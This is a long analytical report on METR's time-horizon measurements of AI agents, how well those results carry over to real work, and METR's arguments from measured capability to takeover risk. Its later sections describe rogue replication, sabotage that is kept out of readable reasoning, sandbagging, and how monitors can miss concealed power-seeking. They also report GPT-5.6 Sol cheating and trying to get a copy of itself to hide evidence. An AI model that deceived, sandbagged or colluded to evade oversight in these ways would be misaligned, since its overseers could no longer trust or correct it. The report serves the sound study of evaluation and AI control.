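Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from models passing through a range of task lengths where difficulty hardly changes. GPT-4o, released in May of that year, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes on the enlarged suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour some nine months later, a doubling roughly every 80 days. Over the next nine months, to the release of Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days. Models improving at a constant rate would produce this pattern, because their time horizons would grow quickly through that range and more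 slowly after it. The doubling time of 89 days since 2024 includes the fast period, so it probably overstates how quickly ability was growing. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons themselves have grown exponentially.

The same problem may return with much longer tasks. In March 2026, Cotra questioned whether time horizons would still make sense once they reached several weeks. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is easier to split up, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller ones. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies managing others that do the individual tasks. Its time horizon could then rise sharply after a small improvement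 in ability.

Cotra thought this would probably not work completely, because splitting up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. A team can work on separable parts at the same time, so long projects that are easy to divide would get a lower difficulty rating.

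### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted what the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Extending the 2019 to 2025 growth rate gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at around 15 and 40 hours.

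Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. The results behind METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 changed her mind more than the estimate itself. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months of progress left in the year, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of it. Her new guess for the year-end time horizon was over 100 hours.

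METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the March guess. The January forecast was based mainly on a trend through many models, while the March revision gave a lot of weight to one new model whose estimate had a very wide confidence interval.

Even so, the November figure does not show which forecast was better, because both forecasts were about tasks like those in the old suite and METR measured the 27-hour time horizon on different tasks. Cotra anticipated this problem in March, when she wrote that her colleagues might struggle to create similar tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of the year. The old suite's last result, in May, was at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval extending to 55 hours. After that result, a time horizon of 100 hours by December on tasks like the old ones would be surprising, but METR no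 longer has a test that could rule it out.

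## Judging whether test results carry over to real work

External validity is how far a test result holds outside the test. An agent is usually much less likely to succeed at an ordinary job than at one of METR's tasks of the same length, and several studies roughly estimate the difference.

### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary jobs

Suppose a software engineer has to make an online shop's checkout page faster before a sale on Friday. She knows the code well and remembers that an earlier attempt broke the payment system. Nobody has told her how fast the page needs to be, so she has to ask. Two colleagues are changing the same code that week, and a mistake could stop the shop from taking orders.

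In a METR version of this task, the instructions would give a target loading time and the agent would start with all the files it needed. Nobody else would edit the code. A program would measure the page's speed at the end, and if the agent broke the payment system, the only consequence would be one failed attempt.

METR has much better evidence about some of these differences than others. Its evidence on familiarity with the work is the small comparison in which maintainers of METR's own code were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. Its evidence on unclear goals comes from the judgement tasks of November 2026, where models did worse than on coding. It also has two studies on automatic scoring, in which programmers reviewed the agents' code.

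METR's tasks provide almost no evidence about how well agents work with other people. Kwa, writing for METR, notes that none of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a human, although most projects that last months require collaboration. The tasks also provide little evidence about serious mistakes, because very few of them penalize a single error. METR included few such tasks partly to save money, since it would still have to pay a person who ruined an attempt after six hours.

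### Messy and clean tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of several differences at once. They listed 16 features that make real work "messy", such as a changing environment, a scarce resource or a mistake that can't be undone. They scored each task that takes people at least a minute, giving it one point per feature. The average score was about 3 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

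Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that scores 3 would have around a 10% chance on an equally long task that scores 8. The data don't show what happens above 8, where much professional work probably lies.

Success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite, so messiness seemed to delay progress without stopping it. But even the messier half was fairly clean compared with ordinary work.

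### Time horizons outside software

In July 2025, METR applied its method to other kinds of work. It mostly used scores that other researchers had published, and its estimates of how long the tasks take people were rougher than those in its own suite. Time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. For visual computer use, in which an agent looks at a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception.

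An agent with a two-hour time horizon in software would therefore have had a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, computer use would reach a given time horizon three to four years after software did. The ratio describes models from mid-2025 and may have changed since.

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the time horizons differed widely. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Kwa's most extreme example is making coffee in the real world. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for that at about two minutes, whereas its time horizon on METR's software tasks was about two hours.

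Even within software, a task's length can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and the models' success rate. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. Prices may be a worse measure of hours than he assumed, or the jobs may be hard for AI for reasons unrelated to their length.

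### Code that passes the tests but needs more work

A scoring program checks only what its author thought to test. A project's maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with its own documentation and tests. METR calls this broader judgement holistic scoring.

In August 2025, METR published a comparison of scoring by tests and scoring by human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed a sample of the code by hand and judged that none of it was ready to merge into the projects' official versions.

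Even so, the agent had done most of the work in the attempts that passed. METR estimated that a developer would need about 26 minutes to make the code from such an attempt acceptable, roughly a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. The agent might therefore have saved a developer time as an assistant, though it would have failed as a replacement.

The study covered only 18 tasks and one model, so it could not establish a precise failure rate. METR followed it with a larger study in March 2026. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

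Maintainers also disagree about what good code is, so METR had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only about two thirds of these. METR adjusted for this when it calculated that maintainers would reject about half of the passing AI changes, so the figure is not just a result of strict reviewers. The agents were at a disadvantage, though, because they couldn't revise their changes in response to comments, as human contributors usually can.

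The agents in this study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write more acceptable code. The problem for the time horizon remains, because METR's scoring programs could be giving full credit to work that a professional would send back.

### The productivity trial of 2025

A time horizon describes what an agent does alone, but in early 2025 programmers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR ran a randomised trial during that period to measure whether AI saved them time. The 16 participants were experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. They supplied 246 tasks they would have done anyway, typically lasting about two hours each. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

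Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

This result does not contradict METR's chart. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model, 3.7, had a time horizon of about an hour on tasks suited to outsiders, while the trial's tasks took about two hours even for people who knew the code extremely well. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the rest.

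The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI's effect on programmers, but its finding about their beliefs is still useful. In a 2026 survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This shows that staff value the agents highly, but the developers in METR's trial also thought highly of tools that were slowing them down.

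METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR warned that these figures probably understated the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helped most, the remaining tasks would show a smaller effect. Some developers refused to take part for the same reason. Some participants ran several agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers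 up more than it had a year earlier, but could not say by how much, and decided to change the experiment's design.

### Witkin's case against the graph

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that METR's chart "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He thinks the analysis of messy tasks should have been METR's main result, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That result was a serious warning about the models of March 2025, but it is weaker evidence about later ones, because success on messy tasks was rising too.

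Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of the full HCAST collection, METR's largest set of tasks, has public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. A model that has memorised a solution gets credit for hours of work it did not do. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's result using only private tasks, but this does not show how much memorisation affected the result, if at all, because the recalculation may have left out a type of problem that the model is good at.

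Witkin's longest criticism concerns how METR measured the time humans take to complete its tasks. METR timed only a few people per task, recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on a task received the bonus for speed. Witkin argues that most people would therefore have earned more by working slowly, which would inflate the models' time horizons.

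METR's decision to leave out failed attempts has the opposite effect. But Witkin is right that METR's original error bars ignored uncertainty in the human times. A five-hour time horizon is not a precise measure of what "humans" can do in five hours.

He is less convincing about the growth trend. He argues that specialists would be much faster than METR's contractors on long tasks but only slightly faster on short ones, so the true range of task lengths is narrower and progress is slower. If the human times were right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, the suite's range would shrink from about 13 doublings to about 10, and a doubling time of seven months would become a little over nine. This correction is meaningful and could be larger for recent models, but growth would still be exponential.

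Two readers gave similar replies. One wrote that the exact values hardly matter if the points keep forming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The other asked Witkin for concrete predictions about where the trend would fail. Some sceptics had predicted when the original paper came out that exponential growth would not appear outside software, and this reader thought METR's comparison across domains had probably proved them wrong.

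### OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks

Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with real tasks at OpenAI and Google, looking at both how long the tasks were and how fast that length was growing. He calculated that the extrapolated time horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He concluded that real work is far messier than the benchmarks and that influential charts are badly misleading.

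The extrapolations convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. For the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, Naam matched the extrapolations to the models the companies were using. The best models on 1 September had an estimated time horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal time horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

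A rough check is possible using OpenAI's own figures, reported by The Rundown AI, on how often the company's agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in. Two success rates are enough to draw a curve like METR's if each range of task lengths is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The last two columns give the resulting time horizons.

| Month in 2026 | Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
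|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie far below the task lengths that the success rates cover, but they are close to Naam's 12 minutes, so he seems to have read OpenAI's data correctly. However, his conclusion depends heavily on his choice of an 80% standard. Between March and October, the 80% time horizon barely changed, while the 50% time horizon more than doubled. The 50% horizon's doubling time was about five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast.

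METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 50% figure for October. This gap doesn't depend on Naam's conversion or on extrapolation from other benchmarks, but the two figures are for different models, and METR and OpenAI were measuring different things.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company estimates how long each task would take a human, but it does not specify whose working speed it assumes. If the estimates assume a researcher who knows OpenAI's systems, they will be much shorter than the times METR's outside contractors took. A difference as large as the one between METR's maintainers and contractors could by itself account for the whole gap at 50%.

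OpenAI also judges an agent's success differently from METR, using an AI system to classify outcomes and leaving out uncertain ones. Its researchers choose which tasks to hand over, presumably favouring those they expect an agent to manage. Both practices could make the agents look better than they would on METR's tests. The Rundown AI adds that the mix of tasks changed during the year, so better choices of task by researchers may explain some of the improvement.

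Other features of the data could make the agents look worse than they are. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in OpenAI's September report involved at least one human intervention. METR's agents get no help, so the right comparison counts only unassisted successes. But a researcher may step in to change the request or save time, even when the agent would have finished by itself.

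Naam's critics also suggested that some tasks may have been impossible, such as a request to fix a fault in a system the agent cannot reach. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite. If more than one in five real requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. Even a smaller share would shorten the 80% time horizon much more than the 50% one, which could help explain why OpenAI's 80% figure is so low and has grown so little.

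The ratio of 33 is a poor measure of how wrong METR's chart is, since METR never claimed to measure delegated work at OpenAI. Naam's warning is still sound, because anyone who used METR's time horizons to predict how long a task OpenAI's researchers could hand over would have overestimated the length by a factor of ten or more. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is consistent with that warning. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and reported that humans remained involved even as agents automated some parts of the work.

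### What a time horizon implies about a job

Suppose a company is considering an agent with an eight-hour time horizon for work that takes a person a day. If the work is a self-contained technical problem that would take a newcomer eight hours, and a program can check the answer, the agent's chance of success should be somewhere near 50%. Even then, its chance depends on the kind of technical work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

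The estimate changes if the work would take eight hours for an employee who already knows the project. A newcomer might need 5 to 18 times as long, which puts the work far beyond the agent's time horizon. The agent would have an even chance of completing work that takes that employee roughly 30 to 90 minutes. If the code also has to satisfy a demanding reviewer, the company is even less likely to be able to use it unchanged. For work done by looking at a screen and clicking, the ratios from 2025 would reduce an eight-hour time horizon to between 5 and 12 minutes.

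These corrections overlap, so multiplying them all together would count some difficulties more than once. A task that requires knowledge of a project often also has unclear goals and demanding reviewers. In OpenAI's internal data, which include many of these difficulties at once, the gap at 50% success was about twelvefold.

Generalizing from tasks to whole jobs is even harder. METR says that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that no program can score. It is also unclear what very long time horizons mean. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or only if it worked entirely alone. METR has no tasks that would settle the question.

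A longer time horizon also does not reduce human work in proportion. Kwa points out that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer. To know how much time an agent saves, a company has to measure how long its staff spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the remaining work themselves.

Whether an agent is worth using can depend on how long its results take to check. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of a set of tasks that would each take an engineer eight hours, its failed attempts are useless, and she can do other work while it runs. If she needs 20 minutes to check each result, a task takes her 4 hours 20 minutes on average, because she still has to do half of them herself. If checking takes four hours, the average is eight hours, the same as if she did every task herself.

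## Arguing from measured capability to catastrophic risk

To draw a conclusion about danger from a time horizon, METR needs a threat model, a description of how an AI system could cause serious harm. The scenarios in its reports on individual models lead towards an AI takeover, in which AI systems would disempower the world's governments and might kill much of humanity. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR acknowledged widespread disagreement about how likely this is in the foreseeable future. The abilities needed for a takeover seemed far off at the time, so METR looked for "precursors", less extreme abilities that would make a takeover much more plausible.

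### Three paths to catastrophe

One path to catastrophe is for AI to speed up AI research. METR set the threshold at AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or that otherwise sets off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. This could be dangerous even if every agent obeys, because a company might handle the resulting systems carelessly or someone might steal them.

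METR thought a tenfold speed-up would probably require agents to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. It reasoned that, at least in some areas, checking and correcting an AI's code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time a researcher would need to write it. If a task takes a researcher 100 hours and checking the agent's version takes 15, the researcher can go at most about seven times as fast, even if the agent writes the code instantly.

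METR uses the term "rogue replication" for agents running and copying themselves outside human control. To do this, an agent would need a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), money, and computers to run on, and it would have to keep its copies running while people tried to shut them down. METR expects this to take much more reliability than its tests require, because the agent would have to hide from fraud investigators and the police throughout.

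An agent could also do harm from inside the company that built it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers this "sabotage risk", which is the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, an agent that helps test a new model might hide signs that the model is dangerous. The agent already has access to the company's systems, and the sabotage might take only a few minutes, so a time horizon is a poor guide to whether it could succeed. The agent would need to recognise a useful opportunity, make the result look like ordinary work and keep its plan out of any reasoning that people read.

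METR assessed sabotage for GPT-5 in August 2025 but left most of that assessment out of its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. METR had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and it thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

### The argument from inability

For automated research and rogue replication, METR argued in 2025 from what the models could not do. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

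1. To cause the harm, an agent needs at least a certain level of ability.
2. If a model had that ability, the test would show it.
3. The model falls well short, and so will models developed over the next few months.
4. The risk by this path is therefore low for now.

The alternative argument, that the models were unlikely to misbehave, is harder to establish. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times in each of three invented scenarios that tempt a model to let someone die, commit blackmail or leak information, and it never did any of these. A model that misbehaved in 10% of such runs would still have about a 4% chance of completing all 30 without misbehaving. The model might also have recognised the scenarios as tests and might behave differently elsewhere.

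METR first concluded that developing models similar to GPT-5 a little further was unlikely to create either danger. By this it meant an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, without important changes in how the models were built or what they had access to. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes. The same proportional increase again would give a time horizon of about 200 minutes.

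GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, was within that limit. But the limit had no date, so the public could not know from it how long the reassurance would last. If OpenAI's next model had been a much bigger improvement, it would not have counted as incremental. METR recognised this circularity and made its next forecast for a fixed period of six months.

### How much ability the harm requires

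For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named a level that it considered still too low for either kind of harm, a 50% time horizon of 20 hours, rather than trying to say exactly where danger begins. An agent at that level would fail about half the time on tasks such as recreating a Flash video game by playing it, or setting up a service that keeps a language model running when hardware fails. METR expected such an agent's 80% time horizon to be around four times shorter, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks.

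METR added that agents usually do worse in practice than on its tests. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treated a time horizon as a rough upper limit on what an agent could do in the world.

This supports the claim about rogue replication well, because replication would involve a lot of messy work while people tried to stop the agent. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because companies can choose which parts of the work to hand over to agents. Many parts, such as making a training program run faster, have results that a computer can check. The gap between tests and real work may be smaller for those parts than for running a vending machine.

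A low success rate is also less of an obstacle when repeated attempts cost little. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a problem would solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts 88% of the time. A company could run all 20 and keep one that worked. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because an agent's attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. An agent trying to escape could not count on getting another attempt, since a failed one might lead its developer to shut it down.

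The most basic objection is that nobody had seen an agent with a 20-hour time horizon when METR chose that figure. METR relied on its experience with weaker agents and on confidential information from OpenAI about some of its assumptions. METR also noted that an agent could contribute to a takeover through sabotage without reaching the 20-hour level, so its conclusion of low risk covers only the two paths it assessed.

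### Whether the test would reveal the ability

A poor scaffold, cheating or deliberate underperformance could have distorted the result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To check how far its conclusion depended on some of these problems, METR counted every successful cheating run as a real success and removed seven tasks that seemed faulty. With both corrections, which favoured the model, the time horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR described as still far from concerning. However, the interval around that figure ran from 2 to 17.4 hours, so its upper end was close to the 20-hour level.

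METR also checked whether its tasks could measure much better performance by constructing a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or over 15 without the faulty tasks. The method exaggerates what any single agent could achieve, because it picks the luckiest result on each task, but it shows that the suite could still measure performance above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's.

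More direct evidence came from two software projects that METR estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game. METR's staff scored the attempts by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each project, counting those by an early version of it. GPT-5 had also failed every attempt, though one of the new attempts at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5 had.

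On sandbagging, METR argued that a model this unreliable would struggle to mislead its evaluators without leaving evidence. This argument looks circular, since a model hiding its abilities would look unreliable. METR replied that it had inferred the unreliability largely from earlier models, whose abilities people already knew from wide use. That reply is reasonable for a model slightly better than its predecessors, but it becomes weaker with each generation, because a model that can work reliably for days may also be able to fail convincingly.

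### The forecast and what happened in 2026

A rise from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours is about 2.9 doublings. That would take 20 months at one doubling every seven months, or just under a year at one every four. METR wanted a more cautious estimate, so it used the bootstrap, which creates many artificial versions of the test results. Each version gave a starting time horizon and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in use internally 60 days earlier, which brought every projection forward by two months. It then took the 97.5th percentile, which only one projection in 40 exceeded.

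The calculation gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, so it judged the overall risk of a takeover from OpenAI's agents over the next six months to be very low. The forecast assumed that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend.

| | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
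|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |
| METR's worst case for OpenAI, April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes | |
| Level METR considered too low for either harm | 20 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
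| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026, new tasks | up to 27 hours | |

The forecast seems to have held for OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was still below the April worst case two months later, although METR does not trust that measurement. Anthropic's models came much closer to that limit, and Mythos Preview apparently passed it. But METR had by then enlarged its task suite, and that change alone had lengthened GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Adjusting Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon for the same increase would give about 10 hours.

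Even so, another leading company's result was close to the supposed worst case. A reader who had applied the forecast to the whole industry would have been too confident. By November, the best public models had also passed 20 hours, at least on METR's new tasks. Once a model passes that level, METR's 2025 argument no longer gives a reason to think it safe, though this does not mean that the model is dangerous.

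### Whether researchers are now ten times as fast

METR found in November 2026 that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, which can be compared with the 2025 threshold of a tenfold speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster the company's researchers would have to work to produce this acceleration. She was giving her own opinion and had not worked on METR's assessment.

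Capability grows because companies train with more computing power and because researchers find more efficient algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth, since 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. Cotra considered 2.5 to 3 times reasonable and used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

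Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that these matter about equally, in which case the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to:

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raised her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

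Both numbers are uncertain. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged whether AI was helping them, so the staff's impressions are weak evidence. Cotra's result also depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, her figure of 2 to 3 times would require only about 3 to 5 times as much labour, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

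If Cotra is right, AI reached METR's threshold at one company within a year of the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's claim that a 20-hour time horizon was too low could still be correct, but only by a small margin, since the best public models had reached up to 27 hours by then and Anthropic had stronger ones internally. METR still thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so researchers may become ten times as fast well before a company can do without them.

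### Relying on the trend instead of a test

By June 2026, METR could no longer rely on its own tests for the second and third premises. It failed to set an upper limit on the ability of Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that its results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic also supported this. It added that a more confident judgement would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

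Two and a half weeks later, METR (2026) had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol either. It judged from the trend and other benchmark scores that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones, so it did not believe the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI went further and judged that the model had not reached "High", the level below.

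This argument compares GPT-5.6 Sol with other models, so it can show that Sol is safe only if there is separate evidence about those models. METR had such evidence for the 2025 models because they had failed long tasks. It had much less for Mythos 5, one of the strongest models available for comparison. The remaining support was the observation that earlier models had not automated AI research and an expectation that the next model would be only somewhat better.

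That expectation is often correct, and METR had support for it from several benchmarks. But it is least reliable when a model improves much more than expected, which is the case that matters most. A trend based on released models can also miss faster progress inside companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

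### Visible misbehaviour as a reassuring sign

Because there was less evidence about what GPT-5.6 Sol could not do, its behaviour mattered more. METR's own runs and incidents reported by OpenAI showed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, in some cases by trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR nevertheless called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment", because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developer's aims.

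METR credited three of OpenAI's practices: avoiding penalising the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, extensively monitoring the model's use inside the company, and telling METR about the incidents it found. These practices make the inference more plausible than the misbehaviour alone would, because they explain why worse plans might also appear in the model's reasoning.

A monitor's success at catching cheating may be almost no evidence that it would catch an attempt to gain power. Cheating is common and often careless, while an attempt to gain power might be rare and well hidden. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating but only 5% of carefully concealed attempts to gain power. Over a month with 1,000 cases of cheating and ten such attempts, the company would catch about 900 cases of cheating but have about a 60% chance of missing all ten attempts to gain power.

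The attempts to hide evidence are more informative because they resemble the behaviour METR worries about and OpenAI caught them. But nobody knows how many similar attempts succeeded. METR's observation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was looking and was willing to report what it found, and modest evidence that it would catch a model trying hard to avoid detection.

METR worries that a successor model that appears to behave better might have learned to evade detection. Visible misbehaviour is evidence that a model has bad tendencies, but also that the developer's checks work. When the misbehaviour disappears, either the model has improved or the checks have stopped working. So although METR seems at first to treat misbehaviour as reassuring and good behaviour as alarming, its position is not impossible to refute.

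How the developer achieved the improvement can help distinguish these explanations. If the developer found and removed training tasks that rewarded cheating, the model has probably learned to cheat less. If the developer penalised whatever its monitor flagged, training would have rewarded both honest work and undetected cheating. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell which happened. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not settle the question, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

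### The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said had the best scores of any model so far on its automated behavioural audit of thousands of simulated situations. The model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had also added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests. These additions help, since impossible tasks strongly encourage cheating, but a model that recognised the simulations could still do well on all of these tests. METR did not test whether the improvement was real.

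In 2025, METR asked whether a model fell below a fixed level of ability, but for Opus 5.5 it asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. One of METR's five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tested reasoning about abstract arguments. Together, these two tasks covered research work that a computer can score and the kind of judgement at which models have been weaker.

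Anthropic judged the model's research abilities to be equal to or slightly better than those of Claude Mythos 5.1, but the model was still far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers. The company's internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

METR's brief tests could reveal an obvious weakness in the model, but they could not measure how fast research was going at Anthropic, so evidence about that had to come largely from the company. METR had already shifted toward company evidence three weeks earlier, when it evaluated Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, and used its own tests only to complement them.

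Six weeks after the release of Opus 5.5, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Anthropic's September statement may still have been true. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and METR's later interval ran from 1.3 to 3. METR's assessment drew on much more internal information and included stronger, unreleased models. Still, its estimate means that readers should not have taken the September conclusion as evidence that AI was having little effect on research at the company.

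### Why a high score is not a forecast of harm

A low score can limit a risk, but a high score cannot show that harm is likely. For harm that depends on an agent acting against its developer's wishes, the reason is clear from a simple formula:

chance of harm = chance the agent is able × chance it tries if able × chance it gets past the defences if it tries

None of the three numbers can exceed 1, so the result can't exceed the smallest of them. If there is at most a 1% chance that a model can copy itself to outside computers and survive there, the chance of harm by that path is at most 1%, even if the model would try at every opportunity and nobody was watching. If the model certainly can, the chance of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the other two numbers.

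80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls these three conditions means, motive and opportunity in its account of METR's finding on small rogue deployments inside AI companies. Even an agent that met all three could have done only limited harm, because it could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation.

Very small chances of harm can matter when companies run agents on an enormous scale. Suppose a capable agent attempts something seriously harmful on one task in 100,000, and the company's defences fail to stop one attempt in 100. An attempt would then succeed on one task in ten million, so a company that ran 100 million tasks a year would expect about ten successful attempts. An evaluator could not measure such a rare tendency with a few hundred test runs, which is another reason METR preferred to rely on agents' inability to cause serious harm while it could.

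Automated AI research needs a different calculation, because the agents only have to do what their developer asks. How much they would accelerate AI progress remains uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases the total research effort, and the greater effort produces more capable AI. Progress would keep accelerating without extra computing power only if the whole loop were strong enough.

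METR's findings at Anthropic persuaded Davidson that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but they changed his mind less about what would happen afterwards. A doubling in speed is evidence that extra labour can still help substantially despite the shortage of computing power for experiments. That shortage could become a serious limit later, if labour grows much faster than the number of experiments researchers can run. Some improvements may also require training larger models, and faster researchers cannot supply the computing power for that.

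## Assessing a whole developer instead of one model

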